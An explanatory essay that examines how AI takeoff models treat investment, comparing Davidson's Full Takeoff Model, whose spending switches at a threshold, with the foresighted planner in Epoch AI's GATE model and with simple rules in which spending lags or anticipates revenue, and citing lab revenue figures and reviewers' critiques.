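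Anthropic's results show how quickly the lab's portion can change. In 2025 it lost more than $8 billion from operations on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, a bigger loss than Epoch AI had inferred from press reports. According to Mowshowitz, it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, about 24% of its revenue. (*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, which came from an accounting revaluation as Anthropic's shares became more valuable.) However, Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If customers spend less than expected, fixed payments like these protect suppliers and leave the lab with the shortfall.

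Peterson calculates how much revenue the labs would need to justify their valuations. He uses the valuations from their spring 2026 funding rounds, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. In his demanding case, investors require a 15% yearly return and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash, so together they need $2.79 trillion of revenue in the tenth year. With a 10% return and a 40% cash margin, they need $733 billion. He then asks what share of all customer spending on AI software and services this revenue would be.

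| Assumed customer spending in 2036 | Share needed, demanding case | Share needed, favorable case |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% | 36.6% |
| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% |

These are shares of what customers spend. Customers receive more value than they spend, so the corresponding capture shares would be lower. Even so, the demanding case looks hard to meet by selling access alone.

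Labs could also seek a share of what customers make with AI, through royalties, payment for results or ownership of businesses. In OpenAI's work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo, for example, GPT-5 proposed experiments that helped cut the cost of producing one protein system by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on that work, but the companies haven't disclosed whether OpenAI gets any part of the sales. However, higher fees discourage the adoption on which later revenue depends.

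### GATE's R&D wedge

GATE's planner counts every benefit of AI research, whoever receives it. A company would ignore benefits that went to competitors or the public, and *GATE* acknowledges that this could bias its investment path substantially upward. An optional "R&D wedge", written ξ, is meant to correct for it by dividing research spending by a number greater than 1 when the planner judges what the spending will achieve. The default is 8, within a suggested range of 2 to 20. For hardware, the paper gives

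∂g/∂I = θ × λ × H^(−φ) × (I/ξ)^(λ − 1)

The left side is the extra growth in hardware efficiency from one more dollar of yearly research. I is research spending, H is current hardware efficiency, and θ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent φ makes further gains harder as hardware improves, and λ sets how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. Software has an equation of the same form.

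As printed, the equation makes the wedge raise the perceived return to research when it should lower it. The default λ is 0.14, so the last exponent is −0.86, and dividing I by 8 makes an extra research dollar look about six times more productive. The paper probably omits a factor of 1/ξ, which appears if I/ξ replaces I before the derivative is taken. With that factor restored, a wedge of 8 lowers the perceived return only to about 75% of its full value.

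The published effect is also small. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, set the wedge to 10 and found that initial AI investment in 2025 "barely changes". Adding uncertainty about how much work AI can automate made a larger difference, and the two together reduced investment from 24% of GWP to around 15%. They report the effect on growth only for the wedge, the uncertainty and a ban on workers changing tasks combined. With all three, GWP grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, whereas in the default version it grows more than 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth with all three still exceeds 30% a year around full automation.

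This is a weak test of whether the capture share matters, because the wedge applies only to research. When the planner buys chips, it still counts the value they create for everyone. A version closer to the table at the start of this section would also reduce the return on chips to the part their owners receive. The wedge is too harsh in another respect because, according to Epoch AI's documentation, it lowers the actual benefit of research as well as the part that investors see.

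The correct value of the wedge might even be below 1. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, notes that companies competing for a monopoly may overinvest in research to strengthen their claim on its profits.

### A small share of a very large wage bill

One argument against worrying about the capture share is that even a small share of the value AI produces would be a lot of money. Potlogea and Ho put the world's yearly labor compensation at about $50 trillion, much of which they think AI would capture under full automation. If AI did a tenth of that work, a 10% capture share would bring in $500 billion a year and a 40% share $2 trillion. Even Nordhaus's 3%, applied to the whole wage bill, would be $1.5 trillion a year, nearly twice the hyperscalers' projected capital expenditure for 2026.

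Today's wages are a poor guide to what customers would pay once AI can do the work, because automating a task makes it cheaper. But the Baumol effect, in which the gains from automation go to the tasks that are still scarce, weakens as automation nears completion because fewer of those tasks are left. Competition between labs wouldn't eliminate the revenue, because prices still have to cover the cost of compute if anyone is to keep supplying it. The owners of data centers could therefore be paid well even if the labs made almost no profit.

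In Peterson's demanding case, about three-quarters of each company's value comes from cash it earns after the tenth year, so labs can spend that money on chips now only if investors advance it.

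## Investment that jumps at a threshold: the Full Takeoff Model

If labs buy chips with money they haven't earned yet, a takeoff model needs a rule for how much investors will advance them. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses one of the simplest, a threshold rule under which spending switches to faster growth at a moment he calls "wake-up". Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Epoch coded the 2023 model, ran its simulations and built a website where anyone can change the inputs.

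### One step through the model

The model moves forward in time steps. According to its technical documentation, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions (formulas that calculate output from inputs): one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Their inputs are capital, human labor, effective compute, the level of automation and total factor productivity, which measures how much output a given amount of the other inputs yields.

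The full draft of Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives simplified versions of these formulas. For goods and services it is

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1 − f)) × C^(0.5f)

where Y is GWP, K is capital, L is labor, C is the effective compute that produces goods and services, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI performs. When f is 0, compute adds nothing. When f is 0.4, doubling compute raises output by 15%. When f reaches 1, compute has completely replaced labor in the formula. Hardware research follows the same pattern, except that capital has an exponent of 0.3 and cognitive work 0.7. The simplified formula for software research has no capital at all.

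The full model uses constant elasticity of substitution (CES) functions, which make it harder for an abundant input to compensate for a scarce one. With Davidson's settings, and ignoring capital, automating half of all tasks at least doubles output but can't raise it more than eightfold, no matter how many AI systems run.

Higher output in one step adds capital and raises spending on compute in the next. Research also improves the technology. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about 5.2 times, and each doubling of cumulative spending on software research doubles algorithmic efficiency about 1.25 times. The model then calculates the effective compute in the new largest training run and, from that, which tasks AI can perform. AI takes over a task once a training run has been large enough for AI to learn it and there is enough compute to replace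 everyone doing it. Labor and total factor productivity follow paths set outside the model.

### Growth rates before and after wake-up

In the draft, wake-up is when governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies recognize that AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year. Davidson expects impressive demonstrations to convince them well before AI produces that much. For the simulations, he needed a trigger that the model could calculate. His best guess is that wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He values 1% of tasks at about $500 billion a year, so the trigger corresponds to about $3 trillion a year.

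These are the draft's central estimates of how fast spending grows after that.

| Spending | Yearly growth after wake-up | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, at first | 97% | 0.7 years |
| Largest training run, later | 22% | 3.2 years |
| World spending on compute | 22% | 3.2 years |
| Hardware research | 17% | 4.1 years |
| Software research | 25% | 2.8 years |

The 22% is a guess at how quickly the world could expand chip production. Spending on the largest training run grows faster at first, at 97% a year, because its developer can also claim a larger share of the world's chips, and that share grows at 75% a year (22% plus 75% gives 97%). The extra growth ends when a single run uses about a tenth of the world's yearly compute. In 2022 the largest run used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than that limit, and Davidson expected the gap to narrow to between 10 and 100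 times by 2030.

The switch affects hardware research much more than software research. Before wake-up, spending on hardware research grows at only 4 or 5% a year, while spending on software research already grows at 20%.

In the draft, the cost of the largest training run rises about 400-fold between 2022 and 2030, from roughly $10 million to $4 billion, which is also about 75% a year. After 2030, it grows only as fast as world compute until wake-up. The jump to 97% is therefore large compared with the lull Davidson expected in the early 2030s, but fairly small compared with the growth he expected in the 2020s.

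The draft is also inconsistent about how fast the training run's share of world compute grows. Its summary gives 75% a year, but the passage that derives the number gives a tenfold increase every two years, or about 110% a year. Davidson's published summary has "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but an instantaneous rate of 72% only doubles the share in a year, and tripling it requires 110%. The higher figure fits his verbal descriptions better, and it would make spending on the largest run grow at 132% a year at first. The effect on takeoff is limited because the ceiling stays the same. A tenfold increase in the share takes 2.1 years at 110% and 3.1 years at 75%.

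### Which links respond and which are fixed

The documentation describes the Full Takeoff Model as an endogenous growth model. This is accurate for most of the model, with the willingness to invest as the main exception.

| Link | Does the model calculate it? |
|---|---|
| From output to capital in the next step | Yes |
| From effective compute to automated tasks | Yes |
| From automation to faster research | Yes |
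| From AI's abilities to the date of wake-up | Yes |
| From output to spending on compute | Partly |
| From wake-up to the new growth rates | No, Davidson sets them |
| From AI profits to investment | No such link |

The closest the model comes to a revenue-to-compute loop is that spending on compute grows with gross world product (GWP), though not with AI companies' earnings. Davidson fixes how fast the share of GWP spent on compute rises, but GWP itself depends on AI, and any extra GWP growth adds one for one to the growth of spending. If AI lifts GWP growth from 3% to 5%, world spending on compute grows at 24% instead of 22%.

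This loop is weak early in takeoff. In the simplified equations, if effective compute doubles or triples each year (a growth rate of 100%), AI adds f × 50 percentage points to GWP growth, where f is the share of tasks AI performs. At 20% of tasks, that is 10 points. AI's contribution exceeds the preset 22% only when AI performs about 45% of tasks, and bottlenecks delay this further. In hardware and software research, AI's contribution exceeds the growth of human effort when AI performs about 25% of tasks. Davidson considers the one-for-one rule conservative, because heavy demand for chips would probably draw AI labor into chip manufacturing before other industries.

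The trigger also does not depend on sales, so wake-up occurs at 6% whether customers spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI or nothing. This makes the rule closer to investment based on expected returns, although no one in the model forms expectations that could be wrong.

### Results

Davidson built up his estimate of takeoff in stages, which helps to separate the effect of investment from that of automation.

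| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Short calculation with rising human investment only | about 8 years |
| Full model with AI automation turned off | about 12 years |
| Full model with best-guess inputs | about 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 2.9 years |

The first two rows assume that investors have woken up and spend at the faster rates, but that developers use AI only for demonstrations and not for useful work. The full model gives a slower takeoff than the short calculation because it includes delays, such as the time before new research spending improves chips. Letting AI do research and produce goods then shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

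The simulations draw each input at random from a range of plausible values. Their median takeoff is shorter than the best-guess takeoff partly because full automation typically requires about 2,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, rather than the best guess of 10,000 times. In many simulations, AI research is also easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The documentation reports slightly different medians from Davidson's summary, with a takeoff of 3.6 years and full automation in 2045 instead of 2043.

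The Full Takeoff Model predicted wake-up around 2034, according to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten that already called that date "way too conservative".

### How much the investment rates matter

Davidson also tested which inputs affect takeoff speed most by moving each one from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The compute needed for full automation had the largest effect, followed by the compute gap between 20% and full automation. The other five inputs he lists concern research and the tradeoff between training AI and running it for longer, and none of the seven is an investment growth rate.

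Rough arithmetic gives a similar answer. In this calculation, there is no AI automation, FLOP per dollar grows 25% a year, and the training run's rising share of world compute covers the first tenfold of a 10,000-fold gap. According to the draft, Davidson would be surprised by annual growth outside 10 to 40% for world spending on compute, or outside 15 to 40% for software research. The remaining 1,000-fold takes about 13 years with both growth rates at the bottom of their ranges and 6 years with both at the top. If effective compute instead grows at a fixed 2.5-fold a year, roughly the draft's pace, a 100-fold gap takes 2.5 years and a 100-million-fold gap, which Davidson also considers possible, takes 17.5. Varying investment growth therefore changes the answer by a factor of about two, while varying the gap changes it by a factor of seven.

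Still, the official ranking probably understates the importance of investment somewhat. The model represents enthusiasm as several separate rates, and the test varies them one at a time. In the simulations, Davidson correlates these rates strongly because he expects fast spending growth in one area to come with fast growth in the others. Epoch AI describes the test as a "superficial sensitivity analysis". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft objects that holding other inputs at their default values can mislead if the effect of one input depends on the rest. The reviewer wanted the effects of single inputs and of pairs of inputs averaged over the possible values of the others.

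The reviewer also thinks the compute gap may be too small. Several of Davidson's arguments about its size give only a minimum, and the reviewer says he should take the largest of these minimums instead of averaging them. Comparisons between people of different abilities, for instance, don't account for some jobs being far harder for AI than others. Davidson concedes this in the draft but still gives the comparisons some weight. He thinks a gap much larger than 100,000-fold is hard to reconcile with how much human ability seems to improve with a modest increase in brain size. A larger gap would slow takeoff and further reduce the relative importance of the investment rates.

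### What a single switch leaves out

The switch needs only a threshold and a few growth rates, all of which a user can change. A model of investors' beliefs would need far more inputs, and Davidson had little evidence to calibrate one. He calls his treatment of investment "hacky assumptions". Astral Codex Ten likewise sees the single date as a convenience, and expects the real wake-up to intensify gradually.

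Making the rise in investment gradual might not change takeoff speed much. Investment jumps at a threshold of 6% and takeoff starts at 20%, so investors have already responded by then. A slower response would mostly delay the start of takeoff.

Investor disappointment is a bigger omission, because the switch can't turn off again. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion at wake-up and its developer can raise its share of world compute tenfold. Under the preset rates, the largest run costs $30 billion five years later. If investors lose patience after two years and freeze spending, the cost stays at $7 billion. The difference equals more than a year and a half of progress at the draft's later pace, and it would be larger if investors cut spending. The model can't produce a freeze or a cut, even if AI stops improving or customers stop paying.

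The rule can also understate how quickly investment rises, because wake-up increases the growth rate of research spending without a one-time jump in the amount. The *Takeoff speeds report* raises this concern about hardware. If research spending has always grown at 5% a year, the cumulative total also grows at 5%, and FLOP per dollar grows at 26%. When yearly spending switches to 17% growth, it takes a little over seven years for the cumulative total to grow at 10%. If investors doubled the budget overnight, the cumulative total would immediately grow at 10%, and FLOP per dollar would grow at 52%. Davidson says such a jump could significantly shorten takeoff.

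The way the code spreads out task difficulty also has an odd effect on when wake-up happens. If a user makes full automation 1,000 times harder but leaves the compute for 20% automation unchanged, the code makes the easiest tasks easier. The compute needed for wake-up then falls about tenfold, and wake-up comes roughly two and a half years sooner, even though the only change to the inputs was to make full automation harder. This matters for anyone using the model to predict when investment will surge.

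The reviewer's complaint that the model has no delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work is also relevant to investment. Davidson replies that he doesn't expect long delays in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and no wary customers. He does make his personal estimate of takeoff time about 30% longer than the simulations suggest, partly to allow for slow deployment. But if investors were waiting for revenue, slow deployment elsewhere in the economy would hold back their spending too, and the model can't represent this effect.

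### A wake-up expected in 2034

The reviewer asked for a check against history, such as starting the model in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years. The reviewer also suggested identifying surprising predictions for around 2027. The spending boom since 2023 allows a similar test, and the model's wake-up date matches it poorly.

The draft put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion, in a year when the largest training run cost around $10 million. If wake-up had happened right then, in 2022, and chip spending had grown at the preset 22%, the market would be about $48 billion in 2026. If AI chips made up even a tenth of the hyperscalers' projected $770 billion of capital expenditure for that year, they would exceed the model's figure for a world that had already woken up. (The comparison isn't quite fair, since the 22% describes all chip production and AI chips can grow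 faster by displacing other kinds. The draft also leaves out rising chip prices.)

One explanation is that AI reached the 6% threshold early, but the estimates below put that date after the boom began, though years before 2034. In the code, wake-up requires about a twentieth of the effective compute for 20% automation, or roughly 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has training compute growing fivefold a year, and the low estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithms improving threefold a year. At those rates, AI would reach the threshold in late 2027. With Davidson's slower assumption for algorithms, it would do so around the end of 2029.

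An estimate based on AI revenue gives a similar result. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of about $150 billion. If sellers capture 11% of the value they create, which is the estimate for consumers, their customers receive about $1.4 trillion of value a year, a little under half of the $3 trillion that corresponds to 6% of tasks. This could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because business customers may differ from consumers and the threshold also counts tasks that AI could do but doesn't yet. Davidson says that measures like this are mostly not straightforward to observe, so nobody can say with confidence whether AI has crossed the threshold.

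More likely, investors increased their spending before the threshold was reached. That would fit the draft's verbal account, in which demonstrations persuade investors, better than it fits the rule in the code. A user can lower the threshold from 6% to, say, 1%, which would correct the date of the jump but not the growth rates after it.

An early wake-up brings full automation forward, but it could make takeoff itself slower. According to the draft, takeoff is fastest when developers can still claim a much larger share of the world's chips after AI becomes very capable, which they can't do if they have already claimed it. In the short calculation without AI automation, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about 7.5 years if the first tenfold increase comes from a rising chip share, and 10 years if developers have already made that increase.

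## Investment chosen by a planner who sees ahead: the GATE model

Davidson had to guess how fast spending would grow after wake-up. Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) instead calculates how much the world should spend if it knew what AI was going to do. Its planner divides the world's output each year among five uses: consumption, compute hardware, hardware research, software research, and other capital such as factories and roads. The planner also splits existing compute between training AI and running it.

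### What the planner maximizes

According to *GATE*, the planner picks the plan with the highest total, over all future years, of

e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

where c is consumption per person, t is the number of years from the start, β is the discount rate and n is population growth. The second part of the formula is utility, the benefit a typical person gets from consuming c. The first part shrinks benefits that arrive later.

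The default discount rate is 5% a year, so utility in 20 years counts a little over a third as much as utility today. Population growth of 0.25% a year offsets a small part of this, because more people will benefit.

The other setting, η, controls how willing the planner is to shift consumption from one time to another. It determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to 37% of what it was. The planner is therefore reluctant to take money from people in 2025 to benefit people who will be much richer anyway. A standard result in economics turns this into a required return on investment:

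required return = β + η × growth rate of consumption per person

The planner requires a return of at least 7.9% if consumption per person grows at 2% a year, and at least 34% if it grows at 20%. An AI boom therefore raises both the return on investment and the return the planner requires, but in GATE's default run the first effect is much stronger.

The planner has to stay within a budget:

consumption + compute hardware + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ GWP

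AI revenue doesn't appear in it. The planner can pay for chips with the output of farms and car plants, and has no lenders to persuade. In the small model's terms, the reinvestment share can far exceed 100%.

### One dollar's trip through the model

If the planner moves one dollar from consumption to compute hardware in 2025, the dollar buys chips that perform 10¹⁸ FLOP a year, ignoring the extra cost of expanding quickly. The chips depreciate at 30% a year, but algorithms initially improve by 70% a year, which raises the effective compute of old chips as well as new ones. The effective compute from that dollar therefore grows for a while after the purchase. Hardware progress only improves chips bought later.

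Some of the chips run AI, which GATE measures in "digital workers", each doing as much of a task as one person. Once AI has had enough training, a digital worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest. With 2025 chips and algorithms, the hardware for each digital worker costs a tenth of a cent on the easiest task, about $32 on a task of medium difficulty, and about $1 million on the hardest. Average pay is about $14,000 a year, based on $50 trillion of labor pay worldwide, so the hardware would cost less than a year of average pay for nearly 80% of tasks.

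By these numbers, what AI mostly lacks is training. GATE treats training as a single run that never ends and makes the share of tasks AI can do, f, depend on the size of that run:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log A) / (log B − log A)

C is training compute, adjusted upward because AI can do harder tasks if it runs for longer. By default, this adjustment is equivalent to a roughly 300-fold increase in training compute. The automated share stays at 10% until C reaches A, about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, then rises until automation is complete at B, about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP.

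At the start of 2025, the largest training run is about 230 times too small to reach A, so spending on training automates nothing at first. After A, each tenfold increase in training automates another 15% of all tasks. The planner can easily achieve the 230-fold increase, because the model starts with about 10²⁸ FLOP a year for running AI, and diverting all of it to training for a little over a year would be enough. No real developer could take over everyone else's chips like this, which is probably partly why GATE's boom starts so early.

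More automation then raises output. In GATE's default settings, output is proportional to (1 − f)^(−1.65) if digital workers are plentiful on every automated task, displaced people move to the remaining tasks, and other capital stays constant. Each step in this table takes about 21 times as much training compute as the one before.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 30% | 51% |
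| From 30% to 50% | 74% |
| From 50% to 70% | 132% |
| From 70% to 90% | 513% |

The extra output enlarges the budget, and some of it buys more compute. The planner decides how to use this output before it appears. Epoch's software starts with a guess at every choice in every year, typically for 160 years, and adjusts them all together until it can't raise total utility any further. The planner's spending in 2025 therefore depends on what AI will produce in 2045.

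### Why the planner spends before there is revenue

A rough calculation shows how much an early start can be worth. Suppose full automation is ten years away and would be worth $50 trillion a year, about what the world pays its workers. Bringing it forward by one year gains $50 trillion, which is worth about $23 trillion today at a required return of 7.9%. The planner would pay up to that amount now for a one-year speedup, even if AI earned nothing in the meantime. At a required return of 34%, the same gain is worth only $1.7 trillion today, although full automation would be worth far more than $50 trillion a year in a world growing that fast.

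Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* describes the same pattern in the simulations. Because automating the economy sooner is so valuable, the planner moves resources from conventional capital into chip factories and data centers while AI still produces little.

In GATE, the largest training run could grow 100-fold without automating any new tasks. Most investors who relied on realized returns would probably stop long before that. The planner keeps investing because, unless users switch on the uncertainty add-on, it knows that AI will eventually do every task and how much compute each task takes. It also counts gains that investors wouldn't receive.

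### What the starting point says about investors

GATE starts with 10% of tasks already automated, a share Epoch bases partly on actual spending on compute. According to a footnote, Epoch holds the other inputs at their defaults and finds the share that makes the model's compute spending match the real share of world output. In the appendix, Epoch instead uses a historical figure, compute's rise to 0.1% of gross world product by the 2000s, which implies 10% automation in the model. The share of spending can be much smaller than the share of tasks because work becomes very cheap once computers do it. Epoch also cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that the task content of production changed by about 10% between 1987 and 2017.

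In Benzell and Fradkin's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), a podcast episode about GATE, the economist Seth Benzell says he has no idea where the 10% comes from. Andrey Fradkin suggests that it might cover things like calculators.

The calibration makes the model's initial spending on *running* AI realistic, but not its initial investment. GATE's starting compute investment is an actual figure, $200 billion a year, but the planner abandons it immediately. Epoch AI explains in the model's documentation that the simulation optimizes investment, so its early figures can be quite different from real ones.

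The calibration attributes spending only to the work that computers already do, not to what their owners expect them to earn later. Investors might spend $200 billion because they doubt that AI will automate much more, because they expect to capture little of the value, or because they can't borrow enough to spend more. The starting share would be 10% in each case, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

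Spending has increased since then. If Epoch recalibrated GATE to the $770 billion that hyperscalers are projected to spend in 2026, the model would start with more tasks already automated, even if AI did the same work as before and investors had only become more hopeful.

### The default results

In the default run, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of GWP. That is 125 times the $200 billion of compute spending that the model starts from, and more than 30 times what the hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026. (Epoch's announcement, published three months earlier, gave a share of 20%.) Potlogea and Ho observe that it is far larger than even the $500 billion Stargate project, OpenAI's data center program.

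World output then grows by 23% in 2027, and growth passes 30% a year once AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. For comparison, Potlogea and Ho cite Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years. An economy growing at 23% a year grows by 2% in about five weeks. Benzell recalls that the default run reaches full automation around 2035 or 2040. According to the announcement, even with modest returns to research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

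Potlogea and Ho call the forecast for 2027 "far too aggressive to be plausible". Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth that fast at about one in a thousand. Benzell points out that output would have to rise by that much on average across the whole economy, including cleaning and mining by hand, and that two years is too short for investment to produce the necessary machines. The forecast also assumed that the world would invest $25 trillion in 2025, far more than it did. Slow growth in 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence against the rest of the model.

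Epoch considers the most important inputs to be the compute needed for full automation, the range of compute over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research. The planner's discount rate and willingness to shift consumption over time aren't on this list, just as the investment growth rates weren't among the most influential inputs to the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch based its list on experience using the model and had not yet published a formal sensitivity analysis.

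Fradkin changed the second of these inputs during the podcast. By default, automation takes place over the last 55% of the distance, measured in tenfold increases, between the largest training run of early 2025 and full automation. When he reduced this to 40%, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028 and full automation came slightly later. At 40%, automation starts later but rises faster, by about 21% of tasks for each tenfold increase in the size of the training run instead of 15%. He found it suspicious that an input nobody can measure changed the results so much.

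Benzell set the compute requirement to 10⁴¹ FLOP, the highest the website accepts, and still got 10% growth in 2030. He thinks a model like this should be able to produce a future without a takeoff. Users can limit the share of tasks that AI can ever do, but Epoch reports that a high limit usually makes little difference until AI reaches it.

### No firms, prices or rivals

Epoch chose a planner partly to avoid guessing how AI markets will work. As a result, GATE has no AI companies, so it can't show what happens when a lab holds back a model or rushes one out to beat a competitor. It also has no wages or interest rates. Epoch regrets this because market prices reflect what people expect, and comparing them with prices in GATE would allow an early test of GATE.

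In a market economy, the planner's required return would roughly correspond to the real interest rate. If savers had the planner's preferences and expected their consumption to grow by 20% a year, they would want a real return of about 34% a year to lend money. Real interest rates are far below that, so either savers don't expect the boom in GATE or their preferences are very different from the planner's.

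Ben Golub defends the planner as a starting point in his review for Epoch AI. He notes that, apart from the side effects of research, a competitive economy would reach the planner's solution if its markets were sufficiently complete, meaning roughly that people could trade claims on every possible future outcome. He would still like to see versions with taxes and subsidies on investment, which are easy to add and could change the timing of automation a lot. He also criticizes the model for using a single, fixed number for how well human and AI work substitute for each other. AI might assist experienced workers at first and later supervise or replace them, and he suspects that letting that number vary would change many of the model's qualitative predictions.

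Competition would also waste compute. Benzell notes that the planner trains one frontier model, whereas several real labs train similar models separately. He would divide GATE's training figures by five to account for five leading labs, but he thinks this might delay the results by only a year because training grows by orders of magnitude. By the automation formula, a fivefold cut lowers the share of tasks AI can do by about 11 percentage points at any given level of total spending on training.

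His main objection is to how the planner saves. As AI takes over, income moves from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. Governments can also change national saving by running deficits, or fund a crash program. He would drop the utility calculation and let users choose a saving rate. With a constant rate, investment would follow output as it does in the proportional rule, and most of the early spending would disappear. Fradkin feels less strongly about this and points out that economists often use a single representative household.

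### Research and the end of automation

GATE leaves out faster research across the whole economy, one of the effects of AI that economists discuss most. In the model, chips and algorithms are the only technologies that improve. Fradkin gives the example of a warehouse that uses AI to decide when to turn on its heaters and coolers. The warehouse becomes more efficient without replacing anyone, and the model leaves out that gain. According to the GATE paper, the omission might make its results too conservative. Including the effect would often produce growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, and the planner's calculation can't handle unlimited consumption.

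Even research on chips and algorithms speeds up only when the planner spends more on it. By default, doubling the spending makes hardware or software improve only about 10% faster, and algorithms can never become more than 10,000 times as efficient as they were in 2025.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects strongly to this part of the model. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he writes that its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people at research, and calls them "fatal". The model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median forecast. He also notes that GATE doesn't separate the compute used for research experiments from the rest, although he thinks experiments use more compute than either training or useful work. He praises the revenue-to-compute loop. As far as he could tell after about three hours with the paper, GATE does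 a better job than earlier models of showing how automation makes money and how that money funds chip factories.

Potlogea and Ho agree that GATE can't produce a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself rapidly without much change in the wider economy. The closest a user can get requires the whole economy to grow at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year. They also note that skeptics criticize the model from the other side, for leaving out robots, market power and the slow spread of technology, and they take the criticism from both sides as a reason to avoid extreme confidence either way. But the two kinds of error may not cancel out. Slow adoption and a lack of robots would delay the early boom, while AI researchers would matter most later, so GATE could be too fast for the first few years and too slow after that.

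Epoch warns against relying on the model near or beyond full automation. Training is valuable in GATE mainly because it automates more tasks, so once AI can do everything people can do, the planner stops training altogether. In reality, AI could still learn valuable work that no person can do. Since a forward-looking planner bases its early spending on what happens in the distant future, errors in modeling that future also affect the results for 2025.

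Some odd results may come from GATE's software rather than its economics. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member says that GATE has more than forty parameters and is solved with a "clunky variant of gradient descent", and that add-ons can make the simulation especially unstable. Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the inputs slightly and see whether it persists.

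### Does the gap mean that investors spend too little?

Potlogea and Ho think their results should move people at least somewhat toward the view that the world invests too little in AI. They admit they can't determine why actual investment is so much lower than investment in the model, and only some of the explanations they offer would mean that the world is making a mistake.

| Possible reason for lower spending | Would it mean the world invests too little? |
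|---|---|
| Investors receive only part of the benefit | Yes, even if each investor chooses sensibly |
| Investors doubt that AI can automate everything | Only if the doubt is unreasonable |
| Investors expect regulation or special taxes | It depends on whether those policies are justified |
| Physical work will need expensive robots | No, a better-informed planner would spend less too |
| People conform or assume that life will go on as normal | Yes |

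The planner's utility also leaves out harms from AI, such as political instability or misuse in weapons. Golub argues that it isn't obvious the world does too little AI research, since companies ignore the harms to others as well as the benefits. Potlogea and Ho agree that these harms should count against their conclusion.

Since 2024, AI spending has risen almost fourfold from GATE's starting figure, bringing it closer to the model's investment levels, but this doesn't settle the question either. Spending might rise this way if investors were discovering that AI is worth far more than they had thought, but it would also rise in a bubble.

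The biggest problem with reading the gap as a mistake is that the recommendation to invest $25 trillion depends on the boom that follows. Potlogea and Ho reject the first part of that boom as implausible. If automation pays off later or less than GATE assumes, the best amount to invest in 2025 is lower. The model can't be used to estimate how much lower until someone works out which of its assumptions is wrong.

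## Investors who wait for revenue and investors who anticipate it

GATE's planner invests trillions of dollars before AI generates any revenue, while a company without outside funding can spend only what its customers have already paid. Once the small model's spending rule allows investment to either lag revenue or anticipate it, we can use the model to estimate how much this difference affects takeoff speed.

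### Spending that lags or leads

In the small model, spending follows current revenue, so compute capital grows at loop strength minus depreciation, sv − d. Suppose investors instead base this year's spending on revenue T years from now. A positive T means they look ahead, and a negative T means they wait. When capital grows at a steady rate g, revenue in T years will be exp(gT) times today's, where exp(gT) means e to the power gT. So

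g = sv × exp(gT) − d

With the same illustrative values as before, sv = 0.48 and d = 0.3, growth is about 12% a year if spending lags revenue by one year, compared with 18% if it follows current revenue. If investors correctly anticipate revenue one year ahead, growth is 46%. Next year's revenue is then 1.59 times this year's, so the industry spends $0.76 per dollar of capital, which leaves $0.46 after $0.30 of depreciation.

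The table adds the earlier rates of progress in chips (25% a year) and algorithms (30%), and shows how long a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take if AI didn't speed up research.

| Spending follows revenue from | Growth of compute capital | Growth of effective compute | Years for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 10% | 65% | 14.3 |
| One year ago | 12% | 67% | 13.7 |
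| Now | 18% | 73% | 12.6 |
| Half a year ahead | 24% | 79% | 11.6 |
| One year ahead, lower rate | 46% | 101% | 9.1 |
| One year ahead, higher rate | 98% | 153% | 6.0 |

A one-year lag in investment delays takeoff by about a year, while a one-year lead brings it forward by three and a half years or more. A lag can't stop growth as long as loop strength exceeds depreciation. A lead has a bigger effect because expecting faster growth raises spending, which makes growth faster. A lead also requires outside money. At 46% growth, revenue covers $0.48 of the $0.76 spent, and outside investors supply the remaining 37%.

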